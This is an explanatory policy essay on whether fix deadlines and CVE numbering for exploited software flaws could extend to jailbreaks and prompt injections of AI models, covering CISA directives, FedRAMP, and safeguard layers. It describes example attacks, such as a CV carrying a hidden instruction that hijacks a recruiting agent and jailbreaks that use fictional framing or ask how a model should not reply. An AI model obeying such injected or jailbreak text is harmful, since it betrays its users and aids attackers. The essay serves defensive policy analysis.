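# Remediation deadlines for jailbreaks that are already being exploited

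## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the defences around a model

US federal agencies have a deadline for fixing software flaws that attackers are already exploiting. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, the arrangement dates from 2021, when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set up its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of such flaws. Jailbreaks and prompt injections use text to make an AI model misbehave, and the question is whether the ones attackers are already using should carry a deadline too.

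### Vulnerabilities, patches and CVE identifiers

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit, for instance to read data, alter it or disable a service. One example is SQL injection, a type of vulnerability nearly thirty years old. A website builds a command for its database from what a visitor types into a box. If the programmer was careless, the visitor can type a command of his own and the database will run it. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw, in this case by passing the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database can never run it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes this as a solution at the root and adds that SQL injection is now rare on websites.

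Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public system that gives each known software flaw an identifier. CVE-2004-2761, for example, covers a cryptographic algorithm that faster computers made insecure. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, each identifier refers to one specific vulnerability, so vendors, researchers and government agencies can be sure they are discussing the same one. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), identifiers belong to vulnerabilities rather than patches, and a flaw should get one even if no patch exists. The rules also bar the organisations that assign identifiers from basing a decision solely on the fact that a product uses AI.

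CISA can order an agency to fix a numbered flaw by a set date because the number identifies a single flaw and a patch usually fixes it. It is much less clear that an attack written in ordinary sentences can be identified as precisely or fixed as reliably.

### Who attacks and who is harmed

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, take in text and produce text. The developer is the organisation that trains a model and controls its safeguards. A deployer is an organisation that builds the model into a product or uses it internally. One company can be both, as Anthropic is when it develops the Claude models and runs the Claude.ai chat service.

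A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to get it to do what its safeguards are meant to block. Suppose a school gives its pupils a homework assistant that will explain a subject but won't write essays. A pupil asks for a scene from a play in which a character reads her finished essay aloud, and the assistant writes the essay. The attacker is the user, as in the definition given by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025). She needs no special access. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes the simplest kind of jailbreak as a single message from someone who can see only the model's replies. Any harm falls mostly on people outside the conversation. In the school, the worst result is a misled teacher, but a jailbroken model can also help someone break into a stranger's computer.

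A prompt injection is a set of instructions, placed in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, that makes the model act against its user or operator. David C's example is a tool for recruiters that scores each CV against a job's requirements. A candidate hides an instruction in his CV to approve him for interview, and the model follows it. The candidate has no access to the tool. The attack harms the recruiter, who is the user, and the better candidates.

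This works because the tool pastes the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV into one long text. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything that came before, and nothing in that process reliably separates instructions from content. If the model can only score CVs, the attack can only produce a bad score, but if it acts as an agent that can send email or run code, an outsider can use the same weakness to direct those actions. NIST also lists theft of a user's private information as a possible result.

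People use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" in different ways. NIST uses "direct prompt injection" for attacks in which the user supplies the overriding instructions, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) accepts that a jailbreak can be a subclass or a goal of prompt injection. The CV example is what both call *indirect* prompt injection. A user who has jailbroken a model has what he wanted and will probably keep quiet, whereas the victim of an indirect prompt injection has every reason to report it if he notices it.

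### One request and the defences it meets

Suppose the recruiter now asks her assistant to read the day's applications and invite the suitable candidates to interview. The model runs on its developer's servers, and a software company (the deployer) built the recruiting tool around it.

Her request goes to the deployer's software, which puts a system prompt before it containing standing instructions, in ordinary language, about what the assistant is for and what it must avoid. The deployer writes these instructions, or the developer does for its own chat products. They are a weak defence because the model receives them as text alongside the request, and NIST describes how hostile text can override them.

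The combined text can then pass through a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes several designs:

- An ordinary language model with instructions to look for harmful content is quick to set up. It adds cost and delay to every request, and attackers can get round it by splitting a task into innocent-looking pieces.
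- A model trained specially for the job runs more cheaply but takes longer to build.
- A probe is a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal calculations instead of its words. It costs little to run, though it generally needs retraining for each new version of the model.

The developer usually runs the classifiers on a model it hosts, and a deployer can add its own.

The next layer of defence is the model's own training. The developer trains the model on examples of refusals and rewards it for answers that human raters or other AI systems prefer. Only the developer controls this layer. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this training changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place. A model that refuses a plainly worded request may comply when the same person rewords it or breaks it into steps.

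In the recruiter's case, the model now uses a tool, the connection to her mailbox, to fetch the applications. A prompt injection enters at this point, after her harmless request has gone through. How much it can do depends on the permissions of the connected tools, which the deployer sets. David C passes on a simple rule from an online discussion among security specialists that a model processing material from an outside party should have no more privileges than that party. An assistant reading strangers' CVs could then not send invitations, but it could draw up a list and leave the sending to the recruiter. Ordinary code enforces limits of this kind, so they hold whatever the model has read. Other such limits require a person's approval before the model runs code, or confine it to a sandbox, an environment cut off from sensitive systems.

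A classifier can also read the reply while the model is still producing it, and stop it partway.

The remaining defence is monitoring after the event. The developer and the deployer can each keep logs of their own service, search them for patterns that the instant checks missed, and send doubtful cases to human reviewers. They can also end a session or ban an account. David C advises deployers to log the model's use of tools as well as its text, since an attacker usually has to refine an attack and the failed attempts may show up first. Logging reduces privacy, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. A ban cuts off a user who jailbreaks a model, at least until he opens another account, but after a prompt injection it would cut off the victim, whose account was used.

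Developers stack these layers because each one lets some attacks through. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of skilled attackers at about 50% when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that get past the safeguards) would be only about 7%, because ten attempts that each have a 93% chance of failing have about a 48% chance of all failing. A safeguard can therefore stop nearly every attempt and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Protection also varies across the industry. In August 2026 the research group FAR.AI reported in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that several leading models fell short of a minimal standard of reasonable, state-of-the-art protection against a chosen set of easily available jailbreaks in weapons and cybersecurity.

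The same model can also have different layers of defence in different places. In *FLARE-AI*, a study of how people report AI flaws (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developers said that a model such as Claude reaches users in many versions and modes, through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. To repair a flaw, developers need to know which version the reporter used and how the reporter accessed it. Most reporting systems collect only the model's name, or leave the other details to open-ended fields with no standard format.

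### False positives

A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. Setting a classifier's threshold more strictly catches more attacks but also produces more false positives. Because harmful requests are rare, even a low false positive rate can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones, then out of a million requests it will block at most 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones.

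Developers sometimes knowingly accept that their safeguards will block harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" around Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026 with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The company set the classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably innocent, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past them would reach only harmless material. Amazon researchers then found a way round the safeguards, and Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block it. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When a request is blocked, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

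Tightening a classifier to stop a jailbreak nearly always blocks more legitimate requests, whereas a patch for SQL injection doesn't affect a website's honest visitors. A developer working to a deadline would have less time to reduce the number of legitimate requests blocked.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Fable 5 is a hosted model, so it runs on its developer's or a cloud provider's servers, and the developer can change its safeguards centrally. In June 2026, after the US government learned of the Amazon finding, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5, that barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. When the controls ended, it brought Fable 5 back with the new classifier already in place, and users did not have to install anything. With ordinary software, a vendor's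 patch protects customers only once they install it, which is why CISA addresses its deadlines to the agencies that run the software. For a hosted model, the developer does most of the remediation, though the deployer still has to maintain its own instructions and tool permissions.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, can be downloaded by anyone. The developer cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone who has the parameters can also train away the model's refusals, an attack that NIST lists under model control. The *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind hosted ones in late 2025.

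| Defence | Who controls it on a hosted model | What happens to it on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Comes with the download, but whoever holds a copy can undo it |
| System prompt | Deployer, or the developer in its own products | Whoever runs the copy writes it |
| Safety classifiers | Developer; a deployer can add its own | They work only if whoever runs the copy installs them |
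| Tool permissions | Deployer | Whoever runs the copy sets them |
| Monitoring and bans | Developer and deployer, each for its own service | The developer has no view of use; a deployer can still watch its own users |

A company that builds a product on an open-weight model can still defend it well because, as the right-hand column shows, the company controls nearly all the defences. Someone who downloads the model to misuse it will install none of them, and after release the developer can do little to stop that person except publish a safer version, which they have no reason to adopt.

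## How fix deadlines work for exploited software flaws

Attackers use less than 4% of the flaws that have CVE identifiers, according to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 directive that created the KEV catalogue. CISA based its deadlines on this finding. Of the flaws they did use, attackers were using 42% on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days. Severity scores such as CVSS were a poor guide to which flaws attackers would use, because the scores don't reflect whether anyone has used a flaw in an attack. Many flaws that score as critical have only worked in a laboratory. CISA therefore told agencies to start with the flaws that attackers were already using.

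### How a flaw gets onto the list

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for listing a flaw. The flaw must have a CVE identifier, there must be reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and there must be a clear action for the affected organisation to take, usually installing a vendor update.

CISA counts failed attacks as exploitation, including attacks on a honeypot, a decoy system set up to attract intruders. It does not count scanning for vulnerable systems, security research or publishing code that demonstrates an attack. Most of its evidence comes from security vendors, researchers and partner governments, and its own analysts search public sources every day. If a product's vendor says that attackers are exploiting a flaw, CISA accepts the statement. If a news outlet or an academic paper reports exploitation, CISA checks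 the original source and leaves the flaw out of the catalogue if it still has doubts. CISA says it updates the catalogue within 24 hours of having the evidence.

CISA removes an entry only when the vendor's update causes a problem more serious than the flaw. It puts the entry back once the vendor has corrected the update.

### What an agency must do when no fix exists

CISA lists a flaw only when agencies can act on it, so an agency should never face a deadline to install a patch that doesn't exist. But the required action can be to stop using the product. If the vendor no longer supports the product, or the agency cannot install the update in time, the 2021 directive requires the agency to remove the product from its network. Isolating the product so that attackers can't easily reach it or its data counts as removal. CISA grants no waivers, but it asks agencies having difficulty to contact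 it to discuss their options.

The 2026 directive that replaced this one is less clear on the point. According to the law firm Wiley Rein in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the new guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch, or flaws that attackers are using but CISA has not yet listed. Under the guidance, agencies should normally install the available patch, and should contact CISA about special cases.

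Removing an old server is a tolerable last resort because only one agency loses the product. Taking a hosted AI model out of service can affect far more people, as the suspension of Fable 5 did in June 2026.

### From a two-week window to a table

A binding operational directive is an order that civilian agencies of the US executive branch must follow. CISA's first directive on this subject, issued in May 2015, covered critical flaws in internet-facing systems. CISA's *BOD 19-02* replaced it in 2019. The 2021 directive added the KEV catalogue and gave agencies two weeks to fix most flaws and six months to fix those with identifiers from before 2021. CISA could shorten either deadline if the risk was grave.

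On 10 June 2026 CISA issued Directive 26-04, which, as ExecutiveGov reports, revoked both the 2019 and the 2021 directives. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives AI as one reason for the change: attackers who use it may need less time to exploit a flaw after the vendor releases a patch. The directive also lets agencies put off work on flaws that pose little risk. How long an agency has now depends on four questions:

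- **Public exposure.** Can people on a public network reach the affected system without logging in, or without the agency having any reason to trust them?
- **KEV listing.** Has CISA put the flaw in the catalogue?
- **Automatability.** Can an attacker reliably automate every step, from finding a target to exploiting it?
- **Technical impact.** Does the attacker get total control of the software or all the information on the system, or only part?

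CISA publishes its answers to the last three for every CVE identifier. Each agency has to work out exposure itself, because the same flaw may be on a public website in one department and on a closed network in another.

The deadlines below follow *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide to the directive by CERT/CC, a long-established centre that coordinates responses to software flaws.

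| Publicly exposed | Automatable | Technical impact | Window if in the KEV catalogue | Window if not in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next system upgrade |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next system upgrade |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic triage | 60 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days and forensic triage | 14 days |
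| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic triage | 3 days |

An agency has at most 14 days to fix a flaw listed in the KEV catalog, and only three if the flaw also meets at least two of the other three criteria, for instance if the system is exposed and the impact is total. The criteria don't carry equal weight, though CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* describes the window as depending on how many of the four a flaw meets. An agency must fix a flaw within 14 days if it meets only the KEV criterion, but can wait for the next upgrade if it meets only the criterion of total impact. An unlisted flaw that meets all three other criteria also gets three days, so evidence of exploitation is no longer necessary for the shortest window.

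Forensic triage means checking whether an attacker got in before the flaw was patched. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, sets out CISA's suggested timetable, which starts when a flaw is listed. An agency should work out within two hours whether it has to do triage. By the end of the first day, it should save evidence that would vanish when a machine is switched off and then install the patch, because patching first may destroy the traces of a break-in. A written report should follow within 72 hours.

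Deadlines change when the facts about a flaw or the affected system change, so an agency can gain time for a proper fix by making the flaw harder to reach. For example, if a listed flaw gives attackers total control but they can't automate its use, taking the affected server off the public internet extends the agency's deadline from three days to 14.

CISA asked a few agencies whether they could meet these deadlines. At one large agency it analysed, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to come up often. In a LinkedIn post that CyberScoop quotes, he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them today. Wiley Rein calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic".

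Agencies had until August 2026 to revise their policies and have until 7 December, 180 days after the directive, to start following the table. CISA was already setting short deadlines before then. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported an order about PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*. In August, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki, CISA had allowed three days for an old flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database and two weeks for another that is useful only to an attacker already on the machine.

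### A worked example: Langflow

Langflow is a tool for building AI agents. According to MITRE's *Langflow <= 1.6.9 CORS Misconfiguration to Token Hijack & RCE* (2025), versions up to 1.6.9 had a flaw, CVE-2025-34291, that let an attacker hijack a user's access and run code on the server. The flaw arose because Langflow did not properly check where requests came from. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) dates the security update to December 2025.

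CISA added the Langflow flaw to the KEV catalogue on 21 May 2026, with a due date of 4 June, according to the flaw's entry in the GCVE vulnerability database. That was the standard two weeks under the 2021 directive. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-34291* reproduces the instruction to agencies, which was to apply the vendor's mitigations or stop using Langflow if there were none.

Under the new table, the deadline would depend on where the agency ran the software. CISA currently judges that an attacker gets total control but cannot reliably automate the attack. An agency with Langflow on a publicly exposed server would have had three days to fix the flaw and would also have had to look for signs of a break-in. An agency that ran it only on a closed network would have had 14 days, the same as under the old rule.

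CISA has changed its answer on automation, though. In December 2025, when it had no evidence of exploitation, it judged that attackers could automate the attack. If CISA had kept that judgement, the agency with the closed network would also have had only three days. One disputable technical answer can therefore shorten the deadline from two weeks to three days, even for a flaw in ordinary code.

The new rule would have made its biggest difference months before the flaw was added to the catalogue. With the December answers, a publicly exposed Langflow server falls in the bottom row of the table, so its owner would have had three days to install the update. With the current answers, the owner would have had 14 days. In both cases, an agency that complied would have been safe long before CISA had evidence of attacks.

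CISA has also listed a flaw in LiteLLM, software that passes an application's requests on to different AI models. These flaws are in the conventional code around a model, and each has an identifier and an update that an agency can install, so CISA could treat them like flaws in any other program. Their listing is not evidence that the same procedure would work for a jailbreak of the model itself.

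### Whom the deadlines bind

The directive binds federal civilian agencies that use software, and does not require vendors to write patches. It covers systems that other organisations run for those agencies, but not national security systems or certain military and intelligence agency systems. Contractors have to comply only if their contracts say so, though CISA has told agencies to review those contracts. Private companies do not have to follow the directive, but CISA encourages them to.

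CISA has had little power to make agencies meet its deadlines. The 2021 directive required them to report their progress but, as SecurityWeek notes, set no penalty for missing a deadline.

A rule of this kind fits hosted AI models badly, since the developer has to do most of the remediation. If CISA ordered an agency to fix a jailbreak in three days, the agency could stop using the model or ask the developer to hurry. It could do more about a prompt injection, for example by withdrawing an assistant's permission to send email. But a deadline for repairing the model's safeguards would have to bind the developer, and CISA's directives have never bound a software vendor.

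### Cloud services and FedRAMP

Cloud services come closest to an exception. To sell a cloud service to federal agencies, a company generally needs certification from FedRAMP, a General Services Administration programme that checks the security of cloud products. Under the 2021 directive a commercial provider had to tell its agency customers which listed flaws it had not yet fixed, but the agencies remained responsible for compliance.

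Six days after CISA issued the new directive, FedRAMP (2026) announced that its own rules on finding and fixing flaws would become compulsory on 7 December 2026, instead of in June 2027 as planned. A provider that isn't ready can keep its certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke the certification. By the end of November, FedRAMP had not announced a postponement and was collecting progress reports from providers.

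Companies that lose certification lose their federal customers, which is a much stronger sanction than agencies have faced. Some companies have objected that they lack the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. The programme's director, Pete Waterman, replied that companies that can't fix dangerous flaws quickly should not be allowed to sell to agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026).

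The rules allow some flexibility. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) says that providers "SHOULD" fix listed flaws by CISA's due dates, and the June notice explains that they may depart from those dates for valid technical reasons. The rules also distinguish mitigation, which reduces the risk from a flaw, from remediation, which eliminates it. Providers should remediate a listed flaw by the due date even if they have fully mitigated it.

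FedRAMP has a separate set of windows for other flaws, and a partial mitigation can be enough to meet them if it lowers the possible harm to agencies. The windows range from 12 hours, for the most harmful flaws in the most sensitive class of service, to 192 days. They also cover weaknesses without a CVE identifier, which FedRAMP says its older guidance tended to neglect. Of the federal arrangements, this one is the easiest to imagine applying to jailbreaks, because a provider can meet it without proving that the flaw is gone.

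### Disclosure deadlines

Software vendors do face deadlines, mostly from the people who find flaws. A researcher reports a flaw privately and tells the vendor when the details will become public. If the vendor has no patch by then, attackers can learn how the flaw works while its customers are still exposed.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, set the best-known deadline, which is 90 days. If the vendor releases a patch within that time, the team generally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the patch. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90. In July 2025 the team also began a trial in which it announces, about a week after reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the 90 days run out. It wanted to alert companies that build other vendors'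 code into their own products, because they are often slow to pass patches on.

AI is shortening these deadlines too. Anthropic, whose models can find flaws in large amounts of code, now gives other developers 30 or 45 days, down from 90, to fix flaws it finds in their software. Under a deadline for jailbreaks, Anthropic would have to fix flaws in its own models in time.

A disclosure deadline needs no law, and it puts pressure on whoever can write the fix, which for a hosted model is the developer. That pressure comes from the threat of publication, which is weaker if attackers are already sharing the jailbreak, although the developer may still want to avoid embarrassment. Publishing the details of a jailbreak that nobody can fully fix would also help attackers for longer than publishing those of a flaw that will soon be patched.

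### Whether deadlines speed up fixing

The evidence on users suggests that they fix flaws in the KEV catalogue sooner, but that listing alone leaves most of these flaws open for too long. Bitsight, which scans organisations' internet-facing systems from outside, reported in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix an unlisted one. That difference can't all be due to the catalogue, because CISA lists flaws that attackers are using, and a competent security team would hurry to fix those anyway.

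Bitsight also found that federal agencies, which the directive binds, met CISA's deadlines more often than other organisations. This comparison is more useful, since both groups faced the same listed flaws and could see the same due dates. But it doesn't isolate the effect of making the deadlines binding, because agencies differ from private companies in their budgets and software, and CISA scans agencies' systems and reminds them of what they have missed.

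More recent figures are worse. In a blog post quoted by CyberScoop, two CISA officials cite Verizon's 2026 data breach report as finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose to 43 days, about three times the usual two-week window. Most organisations don't have to meet CISA's dates, so these figures are weak evidence of how well binding deadlines work. But they show that publishing a list with due dates is not enough to make organisations that aren't bound by them act, and that performance can get worse while the list is in force.

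For vendors, the evidence is older but somewhat stronger. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to study how long vendors took to release patches. Once a flaw was public, a vendor that had not yet patched it became nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also responded faster to more severe flaws. These findings support deadlines only indirectly, because the study measured the effect of disclosure itself, while a deadline works partly by making vendors want to avoid disclosure.

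Ryan Schoen of Google reported in *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws Project Zero reported in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. Only one flaw that year went past both the deadline and the team's 14-day grace period. There was no comparison group without a deadline, and vendors may have become faster for other reasons. Most were also large companies with enough staff to handle a report from Google. Still, they nearly always finished on time when they knew the deadline in advance and could write a patch that removed the flaw.

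## What counts as one vulnerability: identifying and cataloguing jailbreaks

To set deadlines for jailbreaks, CISA or some other body would need a counterpart to the CVE identifier and a rule for deciding when two reports describe the same jailbreak. Suppose a developer blocks a jailbreak the day before its deadline, and the next morning a user gets the same forbidden answer by slightly rewording the prompt. The developer is now late if this counts as the same jailbreak, but has met its deadline and gets a new one if it counts as a different jailbreak.

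### How the CVE Program tells flaws apart

The main test is whether a vendor could fix one flaw without fixing the other. If so, the flaws should get separate identifiers under the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0*, in force since August 2026. Suppose a website's search box and login box both pass visitors' text unsafely to the database. A programmer could repair one box and leave the other open, so there are two flaws. The thousands of commands that an attacker could type into the search box all exploit a single flaw, because one repair stops them all. An older version of the rules, the *CVE Counting Rules*, makes clear that the vendor only has to be able to fix the flaws separately, even if it doesn't do so. When nobody can tell whether separate fixes are possible, the flaws share one identifier.

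The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that attackers can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Most jailbreaks fit this definition poorly because the user steals no data and disables nothing. The definition also covers conditions that let someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". That fits better if a developer's rules about forbidden answers count as a security policy, which the CVE Program has not settled.

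Under another CVE Program rule, getting past "inherently imperfect" detection should not normally count as a vulnerability unless the detection method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. The rule suits antivirus software, which always misses something, but it also counts against jailbreaks, because safety classifiers are imperfect detectors too. The program's 2024 rules gave a different example of an exception, a product that explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. That wording might have covered a developer that had advertised its classifier as blocking a certain kind of request, but this would be harder to argue now.

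The vendor usually decides first whether a flaw gets an identifier. The CVE Program authorises organisations, called numbering authorities, to assign identifiers, and many of them are vendors that number flaws in their own products. OpenAI is one, and its policy excludes jailbreaks and other problems of model behaviour (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic became one on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). OpenAI's exclusion is not final, because if a vendor declines to number a public flaw or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, have another authority assign the identifier.

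Under the rules, numbering authorities should also generally accept a vendor's statement that its product has a vulnerability. A developer could therefore probably get identifiers for jailbreaks of its models. But if each identifier started a legal deadline, the developer would have a good reason not to seek them.

### Hosted services and AI models

In 2018, a flaw that existed only in a hosted service could not receive a CVE identifier, because the list was for software that customers install or control. Such flaws now qualify and carry a special tag. Microsoft and Google both began assigning identifiers to cloud flaws in 2024, even when customers did not need to act, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024). Microsoft later assigned one to EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in its hosted Copilot assistant. OpenAI generally does not reserve identifiers for flaws on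 its own servers, so many flaws in a hosted model could go without one, including flaws unrelated to jailbreaks.

The CVE Program has been trying to write guidance for AI since 2024, when it set up an AI working group. That December, a member of its board called the matter urgent because outside organisations might otherwise define the scope. The group surveyed its members about which cases deserved an identifier, and the CVE Program (2025) recorded "surprisingly mixed results". By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook that covered prompt injection. The *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (CVE Program, 2025) record the group's view that most problems arise in the applications built on AI models, not in the models themselves. The 2026 rules contain no test for jailbreaks.

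NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes the working group's view further. NVIDIA asks whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks security, and whether an identifier would help people fix that particular model rather than only restate an attack that works on all models. It argues that the answers almost always count against an identifier. It compares a model to a database that an attacker reaches through a carelessly built website, where the flaw is in the website. It makes one possible exception, for a model that someone has sabotaged by poisoning its training data.

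This argument works better for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. A deployer can limit what a hijacked model can do, so it makes sense to attribute the flaw to the deployer's product. When a user jailbreaks a developer's own chat service, the same company controls the model and the application, so attributing the flaw to the application instead of the model doesn't change who must act. Some jailbreaks are also specific enough to fix, such as the one Amazon's researchers found for Fable 5.

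Some security companies want identifiers for AI flaws. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* argues that without them, flaws take longer to fix once discovered. Zafran has a commercial interest in the question because it sells vulnerability management software, but the point is plausible, since two teams can't easily compare notes on a flaw that has no name.

### A reworded prompt

In its guidance on handling reports, CERT/CC observes that a report often describes only one of several paths to a flaw, and that developers need to look for the others before deciding what is wrong. If a jailbreak works the same way, a reworded prompt is another path to the same flaw. CERT/CC took this approach in *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), a note on a jailbreak that relied on questions about a period of history. Users could start the jailbreak through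 the search function or by asking the model directly, and CERT/CC gave it one number.

The CVE test is harder to apply because it depends on what the fix would be. In ordinary code, the programmer can find the faulty lines and see which attacks use them. With two versions of a jailbreak, the developer could block a phrase that appears in only one, so the other would need a separate fix and there would be two flaws. If it instead trained a classifier on many examples of the technique and stopped both versions, there would be one. A less thorough developer would therefore appear to have more flaws, and would get a new deadline for each.

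A reworded prompt probably should not get its own identifier, since the CVE Program's rule for uncertain cases is to assign only one. If the new wording works after the developer has announced a fix, however, the fix was incomplete, and the CVE Program lets a numbering authority treat the remaining problem as either a new vulnerability or part of the old one. This choice matters little for ordinary record-keeping, but it can determine whether the developer has met a remediation deadline. Keeping the old identifier would discourage narrow fixes, but the developer could never close the entry if users can always find another wording.

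### One technique, several developers

When several products contain the same vulnerable code, they share one CVE identifier. If they don't share code, or nobody knows whether they do, each product should get its own. Developers train their models separately, so a jailbreak that works on eight developers' models should get eight identifiers, if it qualifies for any. Models adapted from the same open-weight model might share one, although the CVE rules don't cover whether a model's parameters count as code.

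CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) catalogues two jailbreak techniques under one number, with a suffix for each. One used a fictional scenario and worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The other asked the model how it should *not* reply to a request, and worked on seven. Almost identical wording worked on all the affected services, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a weakness common to many AI systems.

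CERT/CC notified most of the companies on 6 March, about seven weeks before publishing. It wrote that various vendors had sent statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. But the only statement it published is from DeepSeek, which called the attack a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". CERT/CC marked DeepSeek as not affected by the first technique, even though the same note lists DeepSeek among the services where the technique worked. It recorded the status of the other six companies in its table of responses as unknown.

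A shared identifier is useful for warning people, since a developer that hears about a technique can test its own models. It would be a poor basis for a deadline, because readers of the note could not tell which developers still had something to fix, and one developer disputed that it had a vulnerability. Separate identifiers would suit a deadline better because each developer has to repair its own safeguards. A common reference to the technique could link the identifiers.

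### A technique that works on the next version

A CVE record lists which versions of a product are affected and which are fixed. If a technique fails on one version of a model and works on the next, the simplest solution is to list only the later version in the record. For a hosted model, whose safeguards can change while its name stays the same, the CVE Program also allows a record to identify the affected product by date.

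A technique that the developer blocked on one version of a model but that works again on the next is harder to catalogue. In ordinary software, an engineer can check whether the old faulty code has returned. A newly trained model has different parameters throughout and no faulty lines to compare, so the developer can only test whether the technique works. Reopening the old entry would be reasonable, since the developer knew about the technique and could have tested for it before release, but a numbering authority could also defend assigning a new identifier.

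A CVE record can mark a version as affected, unaffected or unknown, but a jailbreak's success rate can be anything from zero to 100%. If a technique worked in 2% of attempts on the first version of a model and 40% on the second, it would be unclear whether to mark the first version as unaffected. Someone would have to set a threshold success rate and a number of attempts. Otherwise, two testers who chose different ones could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

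### A product that gives the model too much access

If the recruiter's assistant can send email, a hidden instruction in one applicant's CV could make it forward the other applications to that applicant. Of the four cases, this is the clearest candidate for a CVE identifier, because the company that built the tool can ship an update that removes the assistant's permission to send email or makes it ask before sending.

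The CVE Program has a rule for products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. If there is a secure way to use that functionality, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier. Otherwise, a single identifier covers them all. An assistant that can read CVs but cannot send email is a secure way to use the model, at least as far as stolen applications are concerned, so under this rule the flaw is in the recruiting tool.

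Numbering authorities already assign identifiers in such cases. One record in the GCVE database lists the exact versions of GitLab, a software development platform, in which an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private discussion. Another, from August 2026, concerns Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a toolkit for building AI agents. A crafted prompt could bypass the step at which a person approves code before it runs, and the recommended fix is to install version 0.8.5. CISA has judged that an attacker would get total control but could not automate the attack, and it knew of no exploitation. CISA's new table already sets a federal deadline for this kind of prompt injection. An agency running the toolkit on a publicly exposed system would have 14 days, and one running it on a closed network could wait for the next upgrade.

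The vulnerability catalogue has two gaps. The first is risky settings that users knowingly turn on. If an AI tool comes with permission to send email switched on, numbering authorities should usually treat that as an insecure default and assign an identifier. They should not assign one if the user switched the permission on herself and the documentation explained what it did. The second gap is flaws in products that were never publicly available, such as an assistant that an agency built for its own staff, which numbering authorities should not number either.

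The update does not fix the model, which will still follow instructions hidden in a CV. The identifier covers the harm that the product allowed, so another product built on the same model may need its own.

### The catalogues

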